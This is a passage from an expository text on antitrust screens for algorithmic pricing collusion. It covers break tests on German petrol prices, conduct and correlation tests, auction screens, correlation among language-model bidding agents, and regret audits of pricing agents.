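Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, applied this approach to German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the design in an article with the same title. The team looked for breaks in four measures of each station's behaviour: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to rivals, and its responsiveness to crude oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter of the software if its best candidate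 breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

Some stations will meet the criterion of two breaks within four weeks by chance. If each of the four measures broke in a random week of a three-year record, about a quarter of stations would have at least two breaks within four weeks of each other. Requiring a high F-statistic reduces this problem but does not remove it. The timing of the breaks is better evidence of adoption than the number of stations that meet the criterion, because most breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, and suppliers' promotional materials suggest that the software was spreading then.

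Adoption dates alone do not show how the software affected margins, because stations that expected higher margins may have been keener to buy it. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects adoption but should not otherwise affect margins. Their instrument was the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software. This share could influence a station's own adoption because brand headquarters may have helped stations with the cost. The instrument would be invalid if headquarters changed the brand's pricing policy at the same time.

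The published study finds that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put the average increase at roughly 15%. For small markets where every station adopted, they put it at almost 40%, compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets, and Bichler and colleagues quote the 28% figure. Margins here are the gap between retail and wholesale prices, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.

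The comparison with monopoly stations makes this evidence stronger than an ordinary before-and-after study. If the software had only helped stations track demand, monopolists should have benefited too. Random errors in the adoption dates could distort the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to produce an increase only where every station had adopted the software.

Clark and Ershov also report that, in markets where all stations adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but its response to price rises did not change. The quicker matching could be learned punishment, ordinary profit-seeking or a simple rule that matches every cut.

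A regulator can cause a similar break. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that a German fuel-pricing rule raised petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre and cut daily price cycles from eight to one. A break test on daily price changes would probably show a strong break after this rule, even at stations whose software had stayed the same. An investigator has to check each cluster of breaks against new laws, taxes and supply problems.

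A break test can be used on an opaque agent because it needs no access to the software. It works poorly if agents set prices from the start or if their behaviour drifts slowly as they learn. Any break it finds may also coincide with a routine software update.

### Does the price rise with the number of adopters?

The German result raises the question of whether sellers adopted the software as part of a common plan. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) offers a test for when an outside developer sells pricing software to competitors. Adopters' average price should rise with the share of sellers who adopt if the sellers coordinate their adoption decisions, but should not depend on that share if each decides alone.

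The prediction for coordinated adoption rests on the developer acting as a cartel manager, since a cartel with more members has fewer outsiders to undercut it. The prediction for independent adoption rests on what sellers will pay for the software. A developer that offered its customers less competition by pushing up average prices would reduce the value of its own product. A seller will pay only for the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it, and higher average prices would benefit a seller without the software even more, because it could undercut the adopters.

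In Harrington's model there are many sellers, and each sells a − bp + dP units. Here p is its own price, P is its rivals' average price, and a is the strength of demand, which varies. The software can adjust prices to a, while sellers without it have to choose one price for all conditions. With b = 2, d = 1, a unit cost of 1 and an average a of 10, his formulas give these average prices:

| Share of sellers who adopt | Adopters, deciding independently | Adopters, coordinated | Non-adopters, when adopters coordinate |
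|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.00 | 4.22 | 4.02 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 4.92 | 4.18 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 5.50 | none left |

An investigator would estimate how adopters' prices vary with the adoption share across markets or over time, after allowing for costs and other influences. Non-adopters' prices also rise when adopters coordinate, but they rise much less and may take time to do so, which makes them a weaker test. Comparing adopters' prices with non-adopters' is even less reliable, because if low-cost sellers are more likely to adopt, they may charge less than everyone else even while colluding. Harrington therefore recommends testing adopters' own prices.

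That test can go wrong if adoption depends on costs. If high-cost sellers adopt first, prices may be highest when few have adopted, which would hide an agreement. The test also cannot detect an agreement among all sellers, including those without the software, to charge the monopoly price. It does not work with only two sellers either, because coordinated adoption requires both to adopt. With three sellers, an investigator can compare a market where two have adopted with one where all three have.

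The variance screen, which treats unusually stable prices as a sign of collusion, would mislead an investigator in Harrington's model. Adopters' prices respond to demand in the same way whether adoption is coordinated or independent, while each non-adopter charges a constant price. The colluding sellers would therefore have the most variable prices in the market.

Harrington treats the German petrol study as a proof of concept for his test, because adopters' margins rose as more of their rivals adopted. But the test's prediction for independent adoption assumes that the market has settled into a one-shot equilibrium, and he calls the assumption that learning algorithms converge to such an outcome "admittedly heroic". Margins would also have risen with adoption if stations had independently bought different agents that then learned to coordinate. Clark and Ershov note that the data do not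 show whether competing stations used the same software, and they describe the apparent coordination as tacit. A positive result therefore supports the claim that the software weakened competition, but when the agents can learn, it is much weaker evidence that firms agreed to adopt it.

### How many alarms would be right?

The screen in the earlier example has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. When 2% of markets were coordinated, about a quarter of its flags were correct. If only 1% are coordinated, that share falls to about 14%. Among 10,000 markets, the screen then flags 80 of the 100 coordinated ones and 495 of the 9,900 competitive ones, so only 80 of its 575 flags are correct.

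In general, if a share r of markets is coordinated:

share of flags that are right = (r × power) ÷ [ r × power + (1 − r) × false-positive rate ]

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct. Choosing the markets more carefully can help as much as improving the test. If the authority screened only markets with a known risk, such as those where most sellers had recently adopted pricing agents, perhaps 10% would be coordinated. With the same test, 64% of flags would then be correct.

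The 80% and 5% are assumptions. To measure these rates, an authority needs markets where it already knows whether the sellers are coordinating. For learning agents, such markets exist mainly in simulations, and a rate measured there may not hold for an unknown agent facing real customers. After an alarm, the authority therefore needs a test that can rule out innocent explanations.

### Estimating demand to test conduct

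A conduct test estimates how customers respond to prices, then checks whether each seller's price is consistent with maximising only its own profit. The estimated demand provides the benchmark, so the test does not need data from a past competitive period. However, it requires sales data for rival products and a believable model of how customers choose between them.

The two-seller market shows how such a test works. Let κ be the weight that each seller gives to its rival's profit, so that κ is 0 under competition and 1 under joint pricing. When both sellers charge the same price p and each serves a share q of the customers, the price satisfies:

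p = cost + 0.25 ÷ (1 − (1 + κ)q)

Suppose an investigator observes a price of 1.646 and a market share of 44.6% for each seller. If the sellers are competing (κ = 0), their unit cost must be 1.195. If they are pricing fully jointly (κ = 1), it would have to be −0.66, which is impossible, so the investigator can reject full joint pricing without any cost data. But a unit cost of 1 with a κ of about 0.37 would fit the observations just as well as competition with a unit cost of 1.195.

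A change in costs can separate the two remaining explanations. If both sellers' costs rise by 0.10, the price should rise by about 0.085 under competition and by about 0.068 with κ at 0.37. This difference is small enough that a slightly wrong demand curve could hide it. In practice, investigators calculate the costs each hypothesis implies and check which set behaves like real costs. Real costs should move with wages or fuel prices, but not with things that affect only a seller's market power, such as a distant rival closing.

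Calder-Wang and Kim's work on American apartment rents is the leading application to pricing software. When one landlord raises the rent, some tenants move to competing buildings. A landlord setting rents alone counts their rent as lost, whereas software that gives weight to the other landlords' profits counts part of it as a gain and recommends a higher price. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) reports their finding that a common pricing algorithm takes competitors' profits into account. This is evidence of joint pricing in a real market, but it comes from a shared service, so it does not show that independent agents price jointly. The shared service is also the subject of lawsuits against the software company RealPage.

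The rental evidence also suggests that pricing software has a benefit. In an abstract that Harrington quotes, Calder-Wang and Kim report that buildings with the software raised rents in booms and lowered them in slumps, compared with other buildings in the same market. But they also report that greater use of the software went with higher rents, including in buildings without it. The rent increases in booms are the opposite of what happened in Ye's simulations, where prices were cut in booms. An authority that looked only for prices that were rigid or fell in booms would have found little to suspect in the rental market.

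*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* extends this kind of work to electricity markets, where a few outside companies supply the software that bids for competing batteries. It finds that the effects of this concentration are consistent with shared software turning the same information about scarcity into correlated bids. Correlated bids do not show whether the software maximises each battery's profit or its customers' combined profit, but the paper also runs a structural test of conduct, which can at least address that question.

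When independent pricing agents are opaque, a conduct test can show that prices are higher than its model of competition allows, but not how they got there. Agents that punish price cuts and agents whose experiments happened to match could produce the same κ. A difference in speed can also look like coordination. In the earlier example of a slow seller and a fast one, an investigator who assumed that both set prices simultaneously would conclude that the slow seller values its rival's profit about half as much as its own, although each seller maximises only its own profit.

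## When does lockstep movement show coordination rather than a shared cause?

Two sellers whose prices rise and fall together may be coordinating, or they may buy from the same supplier. A dependence test is meant to distinguish these cases using residual correlation. Unlike a conduct test, it doesn't need a model of how customers choose between products. Its main weakness is that it depends on how well the monitor knows the sellers' costs.

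### Removing the known causes

The basic test has four steps:

1. For each seller, the monitor fits a model that predicts the price from measured costs and demand.
2. It subtracts the predicted price from the actual price in every period. The remainder is the residual.
3. It calculates r, the correlation between the two sellers' residuals.
4. It multiplies ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) by √(n − 3), where n is the number of periods. If the residuals are independent, the result falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

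Suppose two sellers each set a price equal to 0.9 times a common cost plus private noise, and each ignores the other. If the common cost has a variance of 1 and each seller's noise has a variance of 0.1, the raw correlation between their prices is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.1), or 0.89, without any coordination.

A monitor with perfect cost data would remove all of the correlation caused by shared costs. Suppose instead that its data miss a quarter of the variance in costs, perhaps because they include wholesale prices but not delivery charges. The residuals still share a variance of 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025, so their correlation is 0.2025/(0.2025 + 0.1), or about 0.67.

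| Share of cost variance missing from the monitor's data | Residual correlation without coordination |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 0% | 0 |

More data makes this problem worse. An agent that reprices every ten minutes produces about 1,000 prices a week, enough to make a residual correlation of just over 0.06 significant. A monitor that missed only 1% of the cost variance would wrongly reject independence about two times in three after a week, and almost every time after a month. The formula also assumes that each period adds new information. Slowly drifting prices violate this assumption, and two unrelated drifting series can look strongly correlated, so analysts often test price changes instead of levels.

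Missing cost data can even make competing sellers look more coordinated than sellers at the monopoly price. In the two-seller market, sellers at the competitive price pass on about three times as much of a common cost increase as sellers at the monopoly price. If the monitor misses a quarter of the cost variance, with the same private noise as before, the residual correlation is about 0.66 for competing sellers and below 0.2 for sellers at the monopoly price.

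### Two tests on sealed bids

The standard versions of these tests come from auctions. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derive conditions that competitive bids should meet in sealed-bid auctions where the lowest bid wins the contract. Two of them are fairly easy to test.

Under conditional independence, one firm's bid should not help predict another's once the analyst has accounted for all public information about costs. Cartel members can violate this condition by submitting phoney bids, which are meant to lose and so depend on the bid that is meant to win.

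Under exchangeability, a firm's bid depends on its rivals' costs but not on who those rivals are. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, their bids should swap too. Cartel members can violate this condition by bidding less aggressively against each other than against outsiders.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to contracts for resurfacing roads with oil and gravel in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They divided each of 450 bids by a government engineer's cost estimate. They then predicted this ratio from the firm's distance to the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distances and capacity.

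Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met at least four times, four failed the independence test. Three had rarely bid against each other. The fourth was the largest firm and a rival it had met in 67 auctions, with a residual correlation of −0.52. A negative correlation can be consistent with phoney bidding, since one firm has to bid high when the other is meant to win, but a monitor looking only for prices that move together would miss this pattern.

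The exchangeability test checked whether distance and capacity affected each firm's bids in the same way. Only one pair failed, the largest firm and a different rival, with a p-value of 0.004. This is weaker evidence than the p-value alone suggests, because with 23 pairs there is roughly a 9% chance that at least one would have a p-value this low by luck. However, the owners of both firms had been punished for bid rigging in the 1980s.

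Bajari and Ye asked two industry experts what profit margins were plausible, then compared a competitive model with a cartel model for each suspected pair. The cartel models implied margins far above what the experts believed, and the competitive model had a probability close to 1. Bajari and Ye therefore did not conclude that either pair was colluding, but this result relies on the experts' judgement.

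An early version of the study also had the missing-cost problem, and many pairs failed both tests. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately pointed out that firms familiar with a state's regulations had an advantage there. Adding a measure of that experience removed most of the failures. An outsider monitoring opaque pricing agents would often have nobody who could identify the missing cost.

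The −0.52 may also be partly an artefact of the regression, which included a separate constant for each auction and so forced the residuals in that auction to add up to zero. With three bidders, the most common number, independent noise of equal size would produce a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the other suspected pair had a correlation of only −0.15 across 76 auctions. But the same adjustment would make the test useless in a market with two sellers, because subtracting each period's average price leaves two residuals that are exact opposites, so their correlation is always −1.

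Passing both tests does not rule out collusion either. Bajari and Ye point out that a cartel of all the bidders could have each firm calculate its competitive bid and multiply it by 1.1. The buyer would pay 10% more, but the bids would remain independent and exchangeable, so they would pass both tests.

### Why posted prices are harder to test

Independence is a natural standard for sealed bids because bidders can't see each other's bids before submitting their own. Online sellers usually can see each other's prices, and a competitive seller responds to them.

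In the two-seller market, near the competitive price, a seller's most profitable response is to raise its price by about 0.42 for every 1 that its rival's price rises. Suppose only the sellers' private costs vary, and those costs are unrelated. If both sellers keep adjusting until neither can gain by changing its price, their prices have a correlation of about 0.71, even though they share no costs and are not coordinating. The monitor can remove this correlation only if it can measure both sellers' private costs, which usually requires the legal power to demand their records.

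Exchangeability is also a poor fit for pricing agents. Two competing sellers may fail the test because their different software responds differently to identical costs, while sellers with the same software may respond identically and pass, even if that software has learned to keep prices high.

### What can the order of price changes establish?

A lead-lag test uses timing to look for influence between sellers. The monitor predicts seller 2's residual from its own previous value, then adds seller 1's previous value to the model:

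residual₂ today = a + b × residual₂ yesterday + c × residual₁ yesterday + error

If c is clearly different from zero, seller 1's past prices help predict seller 2's current ones. Economists call this Granger causality, although it doesn't show that seller 1's prices cause seller 2's.

A shared cost that reaches the sellers at different times can produce the same pattern. Suppose that in the earlier example seller 1 pays today's wholesale price, while seller 2 has a contract based on yesterday's. If the wholesale price varies independently from day to day, the sellers' prices are uncorrelated on the same day, but seller 1's price today has a correlation of 0.89 with seller 2's price tomorrow. A monitor without wholesale data would conclude that seller 2 follows seller 1, although neither looks at the other's prices.

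Even when one seller does follow the other, the test cannot show why. A fast seller that always charges its most profitable price will follow a slow one, and so will an agent that punishes price cuts. To tell them apart, the monitor would need to know whether the follower gave up profit by responding as it did, which again requires cost and demand data.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. If two agents respond to each other within minutes and the monitor records prices once an hour, their changes look simultaneous. Agents that have settled on a constant high price make no price changes to test, and agents that never observe a rival's price may produce no lag. The test is therefore most useful for choosing which seller's responses to examine more closely.

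### A screen that tolerates unknown shared causes

*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) tests whether firms could have earned more by changing their bids, rather than whether their bids are independent. This avoids the need to measure every shared cause. The model allows costs to be correlated and to change over time, and it allows firms to have information that the analyst never sees.

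In about 7,100 city and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan, very few losing bids were just above the winning bid. If nobody bids close to the winner, the winner could have asked for more and still won.

Let D(0) be a firm's average chance of winning with its actual bids, and D(ρ) its chance if it had raised every bid by a fraction ρ. Competitive bidding requires:

D(0) ≥ (1 + ρ) × D(ρ)

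For example, if a firm wins 25% of its auctions, raising its bids by 1% should reduce that to 24.75% or less. If it would still win 25%, the increase would be profitable at any cost of zero or more, so the analyst doesn't need to know the firm's actual cost or whether rivals share it.

A second check is whether a firm could have profited by bidding lower. In the city of Tsuchiura, firms won with 22.6% of their bids, and cutting a bid by 2% would have raised the chance of winning to 66.2%. That cut is unprofitable only if the firm's cost is at least 97% of its bid. But a firm with costs that high would have had little profit to lose by raising its bid, which makes it harder to explain why it didn't.

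Chassang and colleagues combine these checks to estimate the largest share of bids that could be competitive. In Tsuchiura, they got a limit of 87% when they considered only a small possible increase in bids. The limit fell to 40% when they added the possible cut and a check for tied bids, and assumed margins of at least 2.5%.

Some outside evidence suggests that the screen detects collusion. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and the gap disappeared afterwards in three of them. The firms in the fourth group initially denied the charges and apparently continued to collude for some time.

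The screen assumes that winning one contract does not affect the cost of the next, which could be untrue for a firm that is running out of workers. Bidders must also be right on average about their chances of winning, because firms with mistaken beliefs can fail the screen without colluding. The analyst has to select auctions using only information that the bidder had beforehand, because selecting auctions that a firm won would bias the estimate. Failing the screen does not distinguish tacit from explicit collusion, and the screen's weaker assumptions reduce its statistical power somewhat.

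The auction test for missed profit does not transfer easily to retail prices. Auction records contain every bid, so an analyst can calculate who would have won at a different bid. A shop's records show what it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at another price, so a monitor would have to estimate demand. Regret audits of an agent's own records also test for missed profit.

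### When agents share a language model

If rivals' agents are built on the same language model, that model is a shared cause that cost data don't capture. A test that looks at each seller's prices separately can miss the resulting dependence between sellers.

Xu and colleagues measured lockstep movement in simulated auctions. They gave three prompts to each of twenty models from nineteen developers, which produced 60 bidding agents. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. They then removed the effects of the orders' known features and compared the residuals.

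At a temperature of 0.3, agents built on the same model had an average residual correlation of +0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) in the strictest analysis, which accounted for all six features of an order and their interactions. For agents built on different models, the correlation was +0.0001. Accounting for only two features gave a same-model correlation of +0.110, so about half of that apparent dependence came from information the simpler analysis had left out.

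The dependence also fell as temperature rose:

| Temperature | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

The downward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but only the same-model result at 0.3 was clearly different from zero on its own. The effect varied by developer, from +0.17 to −0.05. Many of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

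A correlation of 0.053 is also very small, with one agent's residual explaining about 0.3% of the variance in the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting it in a single pair, a monitor would need about 2,800 independent rounds and nearly perfect data on shared causes. Xu and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over 60 pairs and had designed the market themselves. Their result is evidence that a shared model can make bids dependent, but it is not a practical way to catch two particular sellers.

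Using different models might not guarantee independence either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If pricing agents from different developers made similarly correlated errors about demand, their prices could move together without coordination.

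But part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measures errors. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors because they face the same outcomes. A surprising event therefore acts as a shared cause. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the task, since competent forecasters all try to approach the same truth and bidders don't. Their near-zero result for different models is more relevant to pricing, although it comes from one artificial auction.

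### When honest sellers already look alike

A monitor can allow for unmeasured causes by setting its threshold from the behaviour of sellers it believes to be honest. Xu and colleagues set their threshold of +0.50 to +0.81 this way for the Ethereum auctions described earlier.

The range depends on which pairs count as honest. One operator can lawfully bid under several names, and removing pairs that the researchers could trace to the same operator lowered the threshold from about +0.91 to +0.81. Excluding pairs that bid at nearly the same moment, on the assumption that they share infrastructure, reduced it to +0.50. That figure is too low if some of the pairs excluded for timing are real competitors, and the whole range may be too high if some of the remaining pairs secretly coordinate.

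To check whether more data would lower the threshold, the researchers took 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and compared samples of 100 auctions with samples of 3,000. The correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the threshold for these pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. Removing the five strongest common patterns from the bids left the threshold at about 0.83 and made chance correlations larger.

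The same-model correlation of +0.053 is roughly a tenth of the lowest threshold, so a screen set for this market would miss it. But the two results come from different settings. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Ethereum bidders were not language models, and that they connect the two halves of their study by argument rather than measurement. The threshold could be much lower in a retail market with good cost data, or higher if sellers respond to each other's posted prices.

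### Counting independent decision-makers

Some Ethereum bidders whose bids had a correlation of up to 0.992 turned out to be one operator using several names, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues found no behavioural statistic that could separate such cases from a conspiracy. They therefore propose that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to identify coordination from correlated bids.

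The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the bidders' shares. An index of 0.25 is equivalent to four bidders of equal size. On one day, 40 bidding names had an index of 0.0655, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. Grouping the names into 23 known operators and unlabelled bidders raised the index to 0.2277, equivalent to between four and five. When the researchers also grouped names that bid alike, it rose to 0.2782, equivalent to fewer than four.

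The effective number of competitors can help an authority decide which markets to examine. A market that appears to have 15 competitors but has the equivalent of four deserves more attention, and choosing such markets carefully can reduce the share of false alarms when coordination is rare. Calculating the number doesn't require proof of an agreement.

The measurements are less certain than their precision makes them look. The operator labels covered only 24 of 48 bidders on the day used for testing them. Shares were based on who held the highest bid, not on who won. Grouping by behaviour alone was unreliable, and at one setting it split one operator's names into different groups and put two separate operators in the same group.

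Counting decision-makers also doesn't answer the main question, which is whether independent pricing agents are coordinating. The two-seller market has two decision-makers whether they charge 1.473 or 1.925. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents would also correctly count as independent, even when their prices were high.

It is also unclear how to count two firms that use the same language model. With a residual correlation of 0.053, they behave almost entirely like separate bidders, and a method that groups bidders with correlations above 0.80 would not group them. An authority would have to require firms to disclose which models they use, then decide how much a shared model should count.

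## Can an agent's own records clear it of coordination?

Tests of lockstep movement are hard to apply because a monitor seldom knows every cost that two sellers share. A regret audit avoids this problem by examining one seller at a time. The auditor uses an agent's own records to work out whether it would have earned more by systematically replacing the prices it charged with different ones. Two hotels that charge more on weekdays, when business travel is heavier, can both pass because each is responding sensibly to demand.

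*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed the audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extended it to agents that never charge some of the available prices.

### Two measures of regret

Suppose that an agent with a unit cost of c charges price pₜ in period t, and that xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that period at price p, with its rivals' prices as they were. Over T periods, its best-fixed-price regret, which researchers usually call external regret, is:

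best-fixed-price regret = max over p of (1/T) × Σ [ (p − c) × xₜ(p) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

This is the extra profit per period that the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret, or swap regret, uses a replacement rule σ, which can swap each price for a different one:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

For example, σ could change every 1.925 to 1.662 and leave every 1.473 unchanged. It could also change every price to a single fixed price, so calibrated regret is never smaller than best-fixed-price regret.

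If both agents in the two-seller market always charge 1.925, each earns 0.3375 per period. Either agent could have earned 0.4117 by charging 1.662 while its rival stayed at 1.925, so regret by either measure is about 0.074 per period. If both always charge 1.473, neither could have earned more by charging a different price, so regret is zero.

The regret calculation takes the rival's prices as given, so it leaves out any price war that undercutting might have started. An agent that keeps its price high to avoid punishment has the same regret as one that has never discovered that undercutting is profitable. An auditor can therefore catch both agents that punish each other and memoryless agents that drift to a high price together.

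Partial coordination is much harder to detect. If two agents both charge 1.646, an agent that switched alone to the best alternative price, about 1.548, would raise its profit only from 0.288 to 0.298. Each agent's regret is therefore 0.010, roughly an eighth of the regret at the monopoly price.

Hartline, Long and Zhang use an example to show why the audit needs the stronger measure, calibrated regret. Customers value each of two products at anything from 0 to 1, and seller 1 has a cost of 0.1. Seller 1 can tell when a customer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those customers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. This earns it about 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would earn 0.177, so its best-fixed-price regret is slightly negative. But it would earn about 0.191 if it kept the 0.30 price and charged everyone else 0.60. The profit from its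 private information offsets what it loses by not undercutting seller 2, so the loss shows up only in calibrated regret.

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by responding differently to what it can infer about market conditions from its own price. In the two-seller market, the only such equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the competitive price.

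### What the seller has to record

For each period, the seller records the price its agent charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which the agent could have charged each available price. The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the agent didn't charge:

estimated sales at p = actual sales ÷ probability of charging p, if the agent charged p; otherwise 0

Suppose an agent charges 1.925 in most periods but picks 1.662 at random 1% of the time, and serves 62.2% of customers at 1.662. The estimated share of customers served at 1.662 is then 0.622 ÷ 0.01 = 62.2 in one period out of a hundred and 0 in the other 99, which averages to the correct 0.622. Each single estimate is far off, but the average is right even if demand keeps changing, because the agent tries each price at random times, so the auditor doesn't need a demand model.

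In the 2024 version, the agent must have some chance of charging each price in every period. A seller can arrange this by occasionally overriding its agent with a random price. With 15 prices and a 1% chance of each, the override would apply in 15% of periods.

The 2025 refinement drops this requirement by assuming the worst about missing prices. If an agent never charged a given price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did charge. If it charged no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The result is the highest regret consistent with the records, which Hartline and colleagues call pessimistic regret.

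An honest agent can fail this version if it never tries other prices. Suppose an agent always charges 1.473 and serves 47% of customers. The auditor has to assume it would have served just as many at 1.925 and earned 0.436 instead of 0.223. The agent's pessimistic regret is therefore at least 0.213, nearly three times the true regret of an agent at the monopoly price. Hartline and his co-authors accept this because they hold that sellers should have to produce enough information to show they are competing.

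The probabilities may be hard to obtain from an opaque agent. A language model that only outputs a price, for example, does not record the probabilities it gave to other prices. The 2025 paper shows that an auditor can estimate them from how often the agent charged each price over a period, provided that its behaviour changes slowly. The paper leaves open how to check that condition from the data.

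### How much data does the audit need?

The regulator chooses a target regret r and a range of plausible costs. The auditor estimates the agent's regret at every cost in that range, takes the lowest figure and adds a margin of error. The agent passes if the total is no more than 2r. An agent with a true regret of r or less should then pass with probability 1 − α, and an agent with a regret of 2r or more at every plausible cost should fail with the same probability. Between these values there is no guarantee. The number of periods required is:

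T ≥ 2 × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1/π + 1)² × ln(2k²/α)

Here k is the number of prices, and π is the probability of the price the agent charges least often, among those it uses. The regulator could set r at 0.037 so that the monopoly-price pair fails. With 15 prices, a highest price of about 2, a π of 1% and an α of 5%, the formula requires around 120 billion periods. If the agent sets one price every ten minutes, that takes more than two million years. The appendix to the 2024 paper uses a version of the formula that requires four times as many periods.

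This is a worst-case bound, and an estimate can be useful much sooner. For the agent that tries 1.662 in 1% of periods, the auditor can estimate the missed profit from a year of ten-minute prices with a standard error of about 0.018, if sales have no other noise. That error is a quarter of the true missed profit, so the auditor would probably notice that the agent had missed some. For agents charging 1.646, the same relative precision would take about 28 years.

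The formal margin of error protects the audit from passing agents on weak evidence. One simulation in the 2025 paper has a million rounds and 19 prices. The formula gives a margin of about 150 for it, although no seller could earn more than 1 per round, so every seller would fail. When Hartline and colleagues discuss whether the simulated sellers would pass, they compare the estimates with a threshold and leave out the margin. They acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and recommend it mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

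### Judging prices without judging motives

The audit suits opaque agents because the auditor needs to know only what the agent charged and what it could have earned. The audit does not depend on whether a table, a neural network or a language model chose the price, or on what explanation came with it. Hartline, Long and Zhang prefer this to inspecting code, which reveals little about a neural network's behaviour. They also prefer it to testing an agent on simulated inputs, including queries to a frozen policy, because those inputs may not resemble the real market.

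Passing the audit clears only the conduct in the records. Suppose a seller secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and ends up using the competitive one. The seller passes, but Hartline and colleagues prove that no auditor could recover from those records the average regret of the whole coin-flipping algorithm.

The guarantee about the whole market also depends on sellers setting their prices at the same time. In the earlier example of a slow seller and a fast one, both charge more than the competitive price. If the auditor treats each day as one period, the slow seller's sales figures already include its rival's response, so its price is the most profitable one. The fast seller also charges its most profitable price, so both could pass.

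A deeper disagreement is about whether a seller may take its rivals' future reactions into account. Judge Breyer, whom Hartline, Long and Zhang quote, doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore those reactions. A regret limit would come close to such an order, because a seller could not justify a high price by arguing that a lower one might start a price war. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this. They regard algorithms that plan around rivals' reactions as problematic, and they count the resulting outcomes as collusion when sellers stop choosing the best price for each period.

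Their standard allows prices to carry information between sellers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that an algorithm that learns to have no calibrated regret cannot always avoid creating such information. For a broad class of rival algorithms, they construct games in which the players' past choices always contain information valuable to at least one of them. They conclude that rules against all implicit information exchange, which they see in recent Californian and New York laws, conflict with the kind of learning that produces competitive prices. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it does not show that the conflict arises in every market. But it is a good reason not to require an agent both to pass this audit and to set prices that reveal nothing useful.

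### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show that prices can stay high even when one agent is well behaved. In their main model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm that guarantees no regret in the long run. The other, the optimiser, then sets its prices to maximise its earnings against that algorithm.

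The optimiser can do this without threatening anyone, by drawing every price from the same fixed distribution and ignoring what the learner does. Suppose it charges a price of 1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise a price between 0.37 and 1, with probabilities set so that the learner does best by charging just under 1. The probability that the optimiser charges more than p is then about 0.37/p. The learner sells only when the optimiser charges 1, and earns about 0.37 per round. The optimiser undercuts it in the other 63% of rounds, at an average price of 0.58, and also earns about 0.37 per round. Together they make 74% of monopoly profit, which matches the paper's numerical estimate, though the formal proofs guarantee a smaller share.

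If the optimiser undercut the learner in every round, it would earn more at first, but the learner would adapt and prices would fall. The learner has no reason to change either, because it is already responding as well as it can to the optimiser's prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair can be in equilibrium even when each seller is free to switch to any other algorithm.

The results depend on which kind of regret each seller avoids. Some results concern mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose a price whose past profits are clearly lower than another's. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based.

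| First seller | Second seller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No best-fixed-price regret | Any strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing | Near-monopoly prices, with substantial profits for both |
| No calibrated regret | A suitable fixed price distribution | Near-monopoly prices, and neither gains by switching algorithm |
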